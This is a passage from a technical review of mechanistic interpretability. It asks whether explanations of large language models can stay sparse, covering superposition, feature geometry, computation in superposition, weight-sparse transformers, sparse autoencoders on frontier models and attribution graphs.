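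Only the basis has changed, meaning the set of directions used to write down the activations. So a distributed representation makes an explanation dense *relative to a basis*. The fourth premise, that a minimal explanation must name every unit that carries the concept, therefore needs a further assumption about which units are allowed. If only neurons are allowed, leaving most of them out does lose the concept, since the largest 10% of a random direction's coordinates hold only about 44% of its squared length. If directions are allowed, an explanation needs to name only one.

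There is little reason to insist on the residual stream's original coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could apply an invertible matrix to a model's word embeddings and undo it in the weights that read them. The outputs would be identical, but every coordinate would mean something different. They say the same applies to the residual stream. A concept's density in those coordinates therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

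The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so neurons form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Whether single neurons in language models are interpretable is a separate empirical question.

It makes sense to restrict the allowed units, because complete freedom leads to the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues warn about. But the units need not be limited to neurons and heads. One could instead require a single fixed list of features that gives short descriptions of all inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that such lists are less arbitrary than they might seem. It assumes that each activation is a sum of a few features from a list whose directions are suitably well behaved. Roughly, if a list with even one fewer feature still describes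 every input perfectly, it must use twice as many features for some input.

Finding the right list of features is harder than showing that one exists. Shi and colleagues stress that a list can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without containing the features that produced them, because different lists may fit the same data. This problem affects sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for finding features, because their training rewards accurate reconstruction. Someone who defends sparse explanations by changing the basis also has to show that the model uses the new basis.

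### Does the spread grow with size?

The third premise is that the spread grows with model size. For random directions, the number of coordinates needed rises in proportion to the width, from around 340 to nearly 5,500, but the share stays at about 45%. This is enough for the argument, which requires only that the share not fall. However, the same 45% would apply to GPT-2 small, and researchers have found sparse explanations there and in Oskin's model of the same design. If this kind of spread ruled out sparse explanations, it would already have done so in small models. For sparse explanations to fail only in larger models, something else would have to get worse with scale.

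Interference is a plausible candidate because it affects how much an explanation has to include. Suppose again that 100 features are active, and that the explanation must account for a reading to within about 0.1. At d = 12,288, naming the feature is usually enough, because the others add an error of only 0.09. At d = 768 they add 0.36, and reducing that to 0.1 would mean also naming about half of the other active features, starting with those that overlap most. By this calculation, larger models are easier to explain briefly, as long as the number of active features stays the same.

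In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provide the best evidence that overlap shrinks. They trained a version of the toy model on up to 10,240 features, some more common than others, and controlled how much superposition it learned. With weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the error depended on how often the missing ones occurred. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features with overlapping directions. The error then fell in proportion to 1/width over a wide range of feature frequencies, because the squared overlaps did too.

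They then tested four families of real language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and compared the directions that the models use to score tokens at the output. The mean squared overlap between these directions again fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1.

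This is limited evidence against the third premise. Tokens are not concepts, and Shi and colleagues note that the analysis covers only the output layer. Liu and colleagues also show, in slides on the work, that random directions would give the same trend in the overlaps, so we can infer little from it about how training arranges features.

Garg and colleagues raise the further difficulty that overlap between features does not always cause interference. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), with an overlap of 0.6. Reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25) recovers both perfectly. Interference depends on how the direction for *reading* one feature overlaps with the direction for *storing* another, whereas Liu and colleagues compared reading directions with one another.

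Garg and colleagues' main result bounds how many features a layer can hold if the next layer must read each one with a weighted sum. They require every reading to be within ε of the true value for *any* combination of k active features out of m. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that no arrangement of directions can do much better. With more complicated ways of reading the features, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. Since the required width depends on m only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with width.

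The number of features that can be active at once grows much more slowly. The proof keeps every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them cannot add up to more than ε. With 25,000 features and ε = 0.5, this covers any two active features at a width of 768 and any eight at 12,288, so sixteen times the width allows only four times as many active features. The earlier estimate allowed far more because it assumed that errors have random signs, while the guarantee has to cover the case in which they all have the same sign. A trained model does not need to handle every possible combination, so the estimate is probably closer to its ordinary behaviour. Proving an explanation correct for all inputs requires the stricter guarantee.

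The third premise largely depends on how the number of active features, k, changes in real models, which neither paper measures. If a model with 16 times the width also had 16 times as many active features, 1,600 instead of 100, interference would still be 0.36, and explanations would have to mention more features. Garg and colleagues mostly consider cases where k grows no faster than log m, where m is the length of the list of features. Squaring m would then at most double k. This limit on k is an assumption about language, but a reasonable one, since a short text can only be about a limited number of things.

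Width may also stop growing. Liu and colleagues observe that between 70 and 700 billion parameters, a range that includes 10^11, models seem to gain mainly in depth. Extra layers do not reduce interference within a layer. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports training 152 combinations of depth, width and size and finding that the best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. By that rule, a model with ten times the parameters should be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide, which would cut interference by around 27% if the number of active features stayed the same. But the largest models in the study had 50 million parameters, 2,000 times fewer than 10^11.

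According to the rival argument, a model with enough room would give each job its own units, and falling interference alone doesn't establish that. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which almost assumes the argument's conclusion. They admit that the definition is slightly circular, and it leaves open whether 10^11 parameters is sufficiently large. They also predict less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, where inactive neurons use no computation. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction.

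### Features that are not single directions

These calculations treat a feature as one direction with a strength. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) challenged this, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives clear examples. In Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the activations for the days of the week form a ring, and so do those for the months. When Dalili and Mahdavi moved an activation around one of these rings, the model's predictions of day or month names changed accordingly. The activations for age lie along a curve, and moving along it made "senior" more likely than "child".

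A ring lies in a plane, so one needs two numbers to say where on it an activation is. An explanation that allows two directions at a time can describe every month exactly with the same two. If it may use only one direction at a time, it needs a whole fan of them. For an evenly filled ring, 16 directions are enough to keep the error within 10% of the ring's radius, but an error of 1% takes 158. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general lower bound. If a feature fills part of a D-dimensional space of activations with size t, and an explanation may use k directions at a time, with k less than D, then the number of directions needed for an error of ε is at least

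C × (t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. For a three-dimensional feature and one direction at a time, making the error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many directions. Once k reaches D, the problem disappears, because D directions are enough for any accuracy.

In a standard sparse autoencoder, Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 units that responded to the names of months. In their own version, whose units are small groups of directions, they found eight, and the most important group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. But their version reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately.

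Counting fragments instead of planes changes the count for a whole model much more than the count for one prediction. Explaining why a model continues "the month after March is" with "April" may take only a few directions either way, but an explanation that covers every month needs either all the fragments or one plane. The number of fragments also depends on how accurate the autoencoder has to be. If researchers train larger and more accurate autoencoders on larger models, they may find more features per concept even if the models store each concept in the same way.

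Even when a plane is counted as one unit, describing it takes one more number than describing a single direction. In the description-length formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues, with 7 bits for each strength and a list of 25,000 features, an active single direction takes about 22 bits. A plane takes about 29, because it is named once and given two strengths, while two separate directions take about 43. How much this changes the total for a real model depends on how common such features are, which the evidence so far does not settle, according to Shi and colleagues.

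## Computing with distributed representations

A list of active features describes what a model represents at one point in its processing. An explanation must also cover how those features produce the next ones, through weights and neurons that may be used for other computations at the same time. That part of the explanation could be dense even if researchers had the right list of features and only a few were active on each input.

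### Fifteen ANDs from ten neurons

Much of the theory concerns logical AND, because recognising a combination is about the simplest thing a network can do with two features. In *Computation in Superposition*, for example, the task is to recognise valid pairs of a first name and a surname. One neuron can compute an AND exactly. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. But 100 features form 4,950 pairs, so a network would soon run out of neurons if it gave each pair its own.

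*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a more efficient method. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and switches on if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that read both features in a given pair shows whether both are active. Other active features also switch on some of those neurons, but rarely many if few features are active at a time.

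A version with hand-picked subsets is small enough to check on paper. It has six features, A to F, which form 15 pairs, and ten neurons. Each neuron adds up three features, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU:

ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE, CDF

Every pair of features appears in exactly two neurons. Suppose A and B are active. Then ABC and ABD output 1, and the other eight neurons output 0. The reading for "A and B" is the average of ABC and ABD, which is 1. The reading for "A and C" is the average of ABC and ACE, which is 1/2. The readings for three other pairs are also 1/2, and those for the remaining ten are 0. A threshold of 3/4 then gives the right answer for all 15 pairs, whichever two features are active.

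The weight from A to neuron ABC is used to compute both "A and B" and "A and C", so setting it to zero lowers both readings from 1 to 1/2. Each of the 30 input weights is shared by two circuits in this way. When A and B are active, ten of those weights carry a signal, and eight of the ten neurons receive one. Describing a single AND in terms of weights and neurons therefore gives a fairly dense account, even though only one of the 15 circuits is active.

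Sharing reduces the number of neurons but not the number of weights, since 15 separate neurons with two inputs each would also need 30 weights. It also fails when three features are active. When A, B and E are active, the network correctly outputs the three pairs among them, but it also outputs "A and C", "B and D" and "E and F", although C, D and F are inactive.

### When an explanation can ignore interference

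The readings of 1/2 are interference, and an explanation of the ten-neuron network can leave them out because the threshold removes them. In the general construction, averaging removes part of the interference. Hänni and colleagues show that with m features, at most s of them active, and d neurons, the error in a reading is of the order of s² log² m / √d. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the error, and quadrupling the number of neurons halves it.

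Any remaining error carries over into the next layer's inputs. Hänni and colleagues note that this error could grow exponentially if such layers were simply stacked, so they put an error-correcting layer after each one to bring the readings back towards 0 or 1. A network of width d can then run for many layers with about d^1.5 features in each, ignoring logarithmic factors. As weak evidence that real models also correct errors, they cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely affected its output.

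These results concern the limit of very large networks, which may be far beyond 10^11 parameters. In the basic construction, each neuron reads each feature with probability log² m / √d, where m is the number of features, d is the number of neurons, and the logarithm is natural. One of GPT-3's feed-forward blocks has 49,152 neurons, so with a million features the probability is 86%. The layer would need about 360 million neurons for it to fall to 1%. A tighter proof might need fewer connections, but this one does not show whether a model like GPT-3 should be sparsely or densely connected.

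Hänni and colleagues also prove that the AND of every pair of input features can be read off a wide enough layer with random weights. A researcher may therefore find a feature in a model's activations that the model never uses. Hänni and colleagues urge caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders play any part in a model's computation. Some explanations may be too long because they include features the model doesn't use.

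### How much a network can compute

A network can compute far fewer features than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. If a network computes 100,000 pairwise ANDs over 1,000 features, its parameters have to specify which of the 499,500 possible pairs each AND combines. That takes about 1.9 million bits, whatever the network's design.

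In general, computing m′ ANDs requires at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, this takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n² / log n features. These bounds hold even if the network makes some mistakes and only two features are active at a time. GPT-3's residual stream has room for about 10^53 directions with overlaps below 0.2, but the square of its width is only about 150 million.

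Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons and m′ log² m′ parameters. It makes no errors as long as the number of active features stays fixed. For features that feed into few outputs, which they consider the usual case in practice, the construction sends the inputs to small groups of neurons assigned to particular outputs. They call these groups computational channels and report that later work found them in small networks trained by ordinary methods.

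The counting bound limits how short a description of a *whole* model can be. If each of 10^11 parameters held 8 bits and each computed feature took about 35 bits to specify, the model could compute at most about 23 billion features. A full description of a model near that limit would be about as long as the model itself. But specifying each feature would take only about four parameters' worth of information, even if that information were spread over thousands of weights. So sharing weights among features does not by itself make the explanation of a single prediction long.

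### Packing small networks into a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from ANDs to arbitrary small networks. It fits many of these into one large network, as long as only a few are active at a time. The large network holds several copies of each small network's neurons, and each of its own neurons belongs to many small networks. If two active networks need the same neuron, that copy gives a wrong value, but the average over all copies stays close to the right one. The number of small networks that fit depends on their total number of parameters, not their number of neurons.

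Bushnaq and Mendel made a mistake in the calculation for several layers, where the errors in fact grew too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction to fix this. In their version, the large network has D neurons per layer and contains T small ones with d neurons per layer, of which at most z are active. From layer 2 onwards, the typical error in an active small network at layer l is of the order of

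√((l − 1) × z × T × d² / D²)

where the signal has size 1. Take a layer with 49,152 neurons again, and small networks with ten neurons per layer, of which ten are active at a time. With separate neurons for each, 4,915 of them would fit. Sharing makes room for 24,000 with an error of about 0.1 at layer 2, but by layer 96, the depth of GPT-3, the error would be about as large as the signal. The formula omits constant factors, so these figures are only rough. They do suggest that a deep model needs either fewer shared circuits or some way of correcting errors as it goes.

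Most of this error passes through inactive networks. Active networks leak a little signal into them, and they pass it back as noise in the next layer. Inactive networks far outnumber active ones, so if all of them passed on their noise, the error would grow by a factor of √(Td/D) per layer. In the example, that factor is 2.2, so the error would grow by a factor of about 2,800 over ten layers.

Linsefors and Bushnaq use the flat part of the ReLU to keep noise from spreading through inactive networks. A neuron that belongs only to inactive networks has an input below zero, so a little noise leaves its output at zero, and an explanation can leave that noise out. Noise inside an active network does reach the output. An explanation can leave it out only if it is small compared with the signal and varies at random from input to input. A formal proof over all inputs cannot rely on the noise being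 random.

Noise is a reason to expect sparse circuits even where circuits share weights. Any neuron that lets signal through also lets noise through, so a circuit spread over most of a layer would pick up noise from nearly everything else in the model. Linsefors and Bushnaq tentatively predict that each circuit in a real network uses only a small share of the neurons. They say attention or normalisation might reduce noise in another way, which they have not investigated. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors trained toy networks with one computing layer, and their circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons. When she added noise to the inputs, to imitate what a later layer receives, the circuits became sparse.

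### A toy network with a dense solution

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained a one-layer network to see which solution it would learn. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, exactly three of which were 1 at a time. A separate linear readout had to recover the AND of every pair of inputs from the neurons' activations. In almost all pairs, both inputs were 0 on any given example, so the training gave more weight to the rarer cases in which one or both were 1.

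The network learned to connect every neuron to every input instead of forming small separate circuits. Each connection had a weight of about +0.1 or about −0.25, in no discernible pattern, and roughly three quarters of the weights were positive. For any pair of inputs, the two possible weights on each input divide the neurons into four classes. The table shows approximate activations for each class, assuming a bias of 0.05 and ignoring all other inputs.

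| Weights on the two inputs | Neither on | Only first on | Only second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First positive, second negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First negative, second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The third active input adds noise to every neuron, but the readout reduces it by averaging over all the neurons in each class. Each of the 4,950 ANDs therefore uses all 1,000 neurons. The network still learned this kind of solution when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair.

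Newgas offers two reasons why training led to the dense solution. First, using more neurons per AND means more averaging. By an approximate calculation, the variance of a reading falls as s²/d in the dense solution but only as s/(√d log² m) in the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Second, training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours spreading a job across many weights. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten weights of 0.1 that do the same job together add only 0.1.

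The second reason is more convincing than the first. At the sizes Newgas used, the "sparse" construction would itself connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs, so a comparison that holds for very large networks is weak evidence about this one. The dense solution also depends on few inputs being active. When ten or more were active at once, training began to favor cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

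Whether this is computation in superposition depends on the definition. For some researchers, it is enough that the network computes 4,950 nonlinear functions with 1,000 nonlinear units. Adler and Shavit also require the inputs and outputs to be in superposition, but here each input and output has its own dimension. Newgas uses the separate term "compressed computation" for this reason. The readout has about ten million weights, so the network is short of neurons but not of parameters. It also has only one layer of neurons, so noise can't build up across layers as it does in Linsefors and Bushnaq's calculation. A dense solution here is therefore weak evidence about a model with 96 layers.

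An earlier toy network appeared to use superposition to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces the network's advantage to a connection that mixed the inputs into the training targets, and the advantage vanished without the mixing. Researchers later removed that connection and trained on the fourth power of each error instead of the square, which heavily penalises ignoring any one function. The network then learned all 100 functions about equally well, each through five to seven of the 50 neurons. So changing the training objective can make the learned circuits fairly sparse, even in a single-layer network.

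### Training language models with few connections

If shared weights make explanations large, a model with few weights to share should have smaller explanations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested this at OpenAI by training small transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

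Most weights in a weight-sparse model are zero, whereas a mixture of experts has very few zero weights but skips most of its weights on each token. Each neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates uses up scarce connections.

The researchers then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. Their units were single neurons, single attention channels, and reads and writes of single residual-stream coordinates. For each unit, they trained a switch that either left it alone or froze it at its average value over the training data. The training objective combined the error on the task with the number of unfrozen units. They usually aimed for a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a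 probability of about 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its unfrozen units.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quote, and another distinguishes single quotes from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. Freezing the circuit's units while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

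Analysis of a circuit that counts nested brackets also predicted an error nobody had looked for. The circuit estimates a list's nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

When Gao and colleagues made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. With the total size fixed, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. The first result fits the rival argument that larger models can keep their computations more separate. But these models were trained with a limit on nonzero weights that ordinary training does not impose, and weight decay may push ordinary models toward less separation.

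The method is also at least a thousand times short of 10^11 parameters. Gao and colleagues write that going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable "remains a challenge". Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Even at this scale, the circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several units. The researchers expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce very large circuits at this level of detail, and they think some of it may have no simple description at all.

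A small circuit in a sparse model explains a dense model only if the two work the same way. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect them by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote instead of a double one. A second example, with code ending in "return True", worked less well.

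### Small circuits that the model may not use

The 16-fold figure depends on a pruning method that searches for any small set of units with a low task error. Its objective doesn't require those units to do in the circuit what they do in the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test. In that test, replacing an irrelevant unit's activation with its value on any other input must not harm the result, and neither must swapping activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. They found the first requirement alone much harder to meet than requiring the circuit to work with units frozen at their averages.

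A researcher who replicated the method on small models trained on simple English stories also usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models, but saw clear signs that the circuits were unfaithful. One test took sentences that should continue with "he" or "she" and instead counted "is" as correct after a man's name and "when" as correct after a woman's. A model should have no mechanism for this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about ten units for the real task of choosing the pronoun.

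In a circuit for the real task, the head that finds the name now attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its only remaining units responded almost exclusively to names. The full model did depend on attention, so the circuit computed the answer differently.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. They used the second method, which the full model could not have been relying on.

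These tests mostly set the missing units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which seems to give larger and possibly more faithful circuits. The failures also concern the pruning, not the sparse training. Sparse models may well have smaller circuits under a stricter test, but until someone repeats the comparison with one, the factor of 16 is best read as a result about small sets of units that *can* do the task.

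### Larger and more controlled versions

Two projects from 2026 make the activations sparse instead of the weights. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that must express the input to every feed-forward block as a sum of a few feature directions from a very long list. Storing and searching such a list in every layer would normally take too much memory and computation. Their model instead calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number when needed. The features are arranged in a hierarchy, and the model checks only the branches below those it has already selected. In the larger model, which has a width of 2,048, any two directions overlap by at most 0.045.

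Their largest model has 1.3 billion parameters, almost 80 times fewer than 10^11. They estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar ability, which is far less than weight sparsity requires. On tests of how well individual features can be read and manipulated, the models did about as well as a dense model with a sparse autoencoder, or better. The rest of each block receives only the selected features, so there is less doubt about whether the model uses them. But the weights that turn those features into new ones remain dense, so it is still unclear how large a full account of that step would be.

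In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used a small model to have more control over it. Their main model was trained on short children's stories and has five layers of 8,192 neurons, with at most eight active per layer for each token. They looked for sets of neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability of the model's own prediction when all other neurons were set to zero. They found a set of no more than 50 neurons for 14 of 15 prompts, and the median size was 12, or 0.03% of all the neurons. Each set explains a single prediction, the counts leave out attention, and setting the other neurons to zero has the weaknesses already described.

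Korznikov and colleagues also estimated, from a formula they fitted to 35 small models, that reducing the active neurons per layer from 64 to eight would require only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same prediction error. They suggest that this could be a path to larger interpretable models, but all 35 models had five layers and a residual stream of only 256 numbers.

In their most useful experiment for the question of dense explanations, the researchers trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 neurons of the original. The two layers do nearly the same job, but an explanation of the copy in terms of its own neurons would have to mention many more neurons than an explanation of the original. A shorter explanation of the copy certainly exists in this case, and the researchers know it because they trained the sparse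 layer first.

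## Learned features in very large models

A commercial language model has no sparse original to compare it with, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to search for a short description of its activations. They have applied this method to far larger models than those in the circuit searches described so far. At least two of these models have well over 100 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for others, including GPT-4 and the Claude models.

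### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one point in a model, usually the residual stream after a chosen layer. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from a company that builds interpretability tools, gives the calculation in two equations:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Here x holds the model's activations, h the strengths of the features, and x̂ the reconstruction. The calculation runs as follows:

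1. The *encoder* computes a score for every feature in the list, by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x and adding a constant.
2. The *sparsity rule*, σ, sets most of the scores to zero. One common rule keeps only the k highest. Another removes negative scores, and a penalty during training keeps the number of positive ones low.
3. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results.
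4. The *reconstruction error* is the difference between x and x̂. Training adjusts the weights to make it small.

Suppose x has two numbers and the list has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For x = (1, 2), an encoder that projects x onto those directions gives scores of 1, 2 and 2.2. If the rule keeps only the highest-scoring feature, the decoder returns 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 3.2% of the squared length of x. Researchers work out what the third feature means only after training, typically by reading the texts on which it is most active.

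The size of a sparse explanation can be measured by the number of features active on each token, the total number of features, and the error, which is the part of the model's activations that the features fail to reconstruct. Researchers usually choose the first two. If a paper reports 64 active features per token, that may be the value the researchers set for k, the number of features allowed to be active on each token. The informative result is the size of the error at that setting.

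### Active features and the length of the list

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Mack and colleagues cite this figure as a sign of how many features the best models represent. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a list of 16 million features for GPT-4. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also from OpenAI, uses a shorter list of 2.1 million features for one middle layer of GPT-4o, with 64 active on each token.

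Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active on each token. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire presents them as the first public ones for any model of that scale. According to the settings in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, one of them takes 7,168 numbers as input and has four times as many features, 128 of which are active.

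Goodfire has also worked on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports collecting activations for 3 billion tokens at a single layer, which were about 33 terabytes after compression. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model. Goodfire attributes the difference to large models encoding more concepts and finer distinctions, but it doesn't give a count of them.

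Studies that cover every layer are easier to find for smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for all layers of several Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion total parameters. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method, explained below, that covers all layers with one list of features. They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

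| Model | Parameters | Layers covered | Features in the list | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | unpublished | all, in one list | 10 million | 88 | 0.0009% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | unpublished | all, in one list | 30 million | 235 | 0.0008% |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | one | 2.1 million | 64 | 0.003% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | all, one list per layer | 81,920 per layer | 50 or 100 per layer | 0.06% or 0.12% |
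| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | one | 28,672 | 128 | 0.45% |

The active share in the last column varies by a factor of more than 500, mostly because the lists differ in length. Goodfire trained the shortest list in the table, for DeepSeek R1, but this doesn't mean that R1 represents the fewest concepts. Researchers can make the active share almost as small as they like by training a longer list, so it cannot show whether explanations stay sparse as models grow.

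The number of active features is more useful if the error is similar. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports 91 active features for the 8-billion-parameter model and 121 for the 70-billion-parameter model, an increase of a third for nearly nine times the parameters. The larger model's residual stream is also twice as wide (8,192 numbers against 4,096), so by the earlier estimate of interference, √(k/d), the noise in a reading would fall from 0.15 to 0.12. This goes against the third premise of the argument for dense explanations, but it comes from one pair of models, and the number of active features depends on how Goodfire trained each autoencoder.

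### How fast the error falls

Spending more on the autoencoder reduces its error, but slowly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives this fit for GPT-4:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

L is the normalised error, roughly the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses. C is the computation used to train the autoencoder. If C is measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining computation, as on the paper's graph, the formula gives an error of 0.24 when C is one hundred-thousandth. Using as much computation on the autoencoder as on pretraining GPT-4 would still leave an error of 0.15, although this extrapolates far beyond the measured range. Only the second term shrinks as computation increases, and halving it takes about 3,800 times as much computation.

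The constant 0.09 would remain however large the budget. It could come from the limit on active features, or from structure in the activations that a sum of a few fixed directions cannot capture. We can't distinguish these two causes from a fitted curve, and a constant fitted at small budgets may be wrong at large ones.

The error is also a poor measure of how much behaviour is missing. In the 18-layer model, the longest list left 11.5% of the variation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues then replaced all the model's neurons with the learned features, left attention running as usual, and tested the result on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The modified model chose the same next token as the original only half the time, because small errors in early layers changed what later layers received.

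### Tracing one prediction

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations, a *transcoder* describes a step of the computation. It predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input using a few active features, so it can replace the block's neurons.

In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. To explain a particular prediction, the researchers:

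1. run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention heads attend, as well as its normalisation factors;
2. run the transcoder in place of the neurons, hold the recorded quantities fixed, and add back whatever the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and position;
3. calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, which is its activation times a fixed weight.

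After step 2, the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. Everything between the features is also linear, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input. These contributions are the edges of an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the candidate outputs and the errors from step 2. Error nodes contribute to other nodes, but the graph doesn't explain where their own values came from.

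*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas help activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The paper's graph of these influences also contains direct links from Dallas to "Austin", so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

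### How large the graphs are

A full graph is far too large to read. With 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt in Haiku has about 4,700 feature nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues say that even short prompts can have millions of edges. At the same rate, a 100,000-token document would have 23.5 million feature nodes. Text length can therefore affect the size of the full graph more than model size does.

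To prune a graph, the researchers take the absolute value of each contribution and scale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another through paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² counts paths with two steps, A³ paths with three, and so on. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then remove the weakest edges. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, or hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Opposing contributions do not cancel in this calculation, so the reduction does not depend on the net counting that made Oskin's explanations small.

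The size of the graph still depends on the threshold. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the strictest setting left 27 nodes, the default 55 and the loosest 236. The completeness scores, which measure how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, were 0.58, 0.70 and 0.87 respectively. Moving from the default to the loosest setting therefore added 181 nodes and raised completeness by 0.17.

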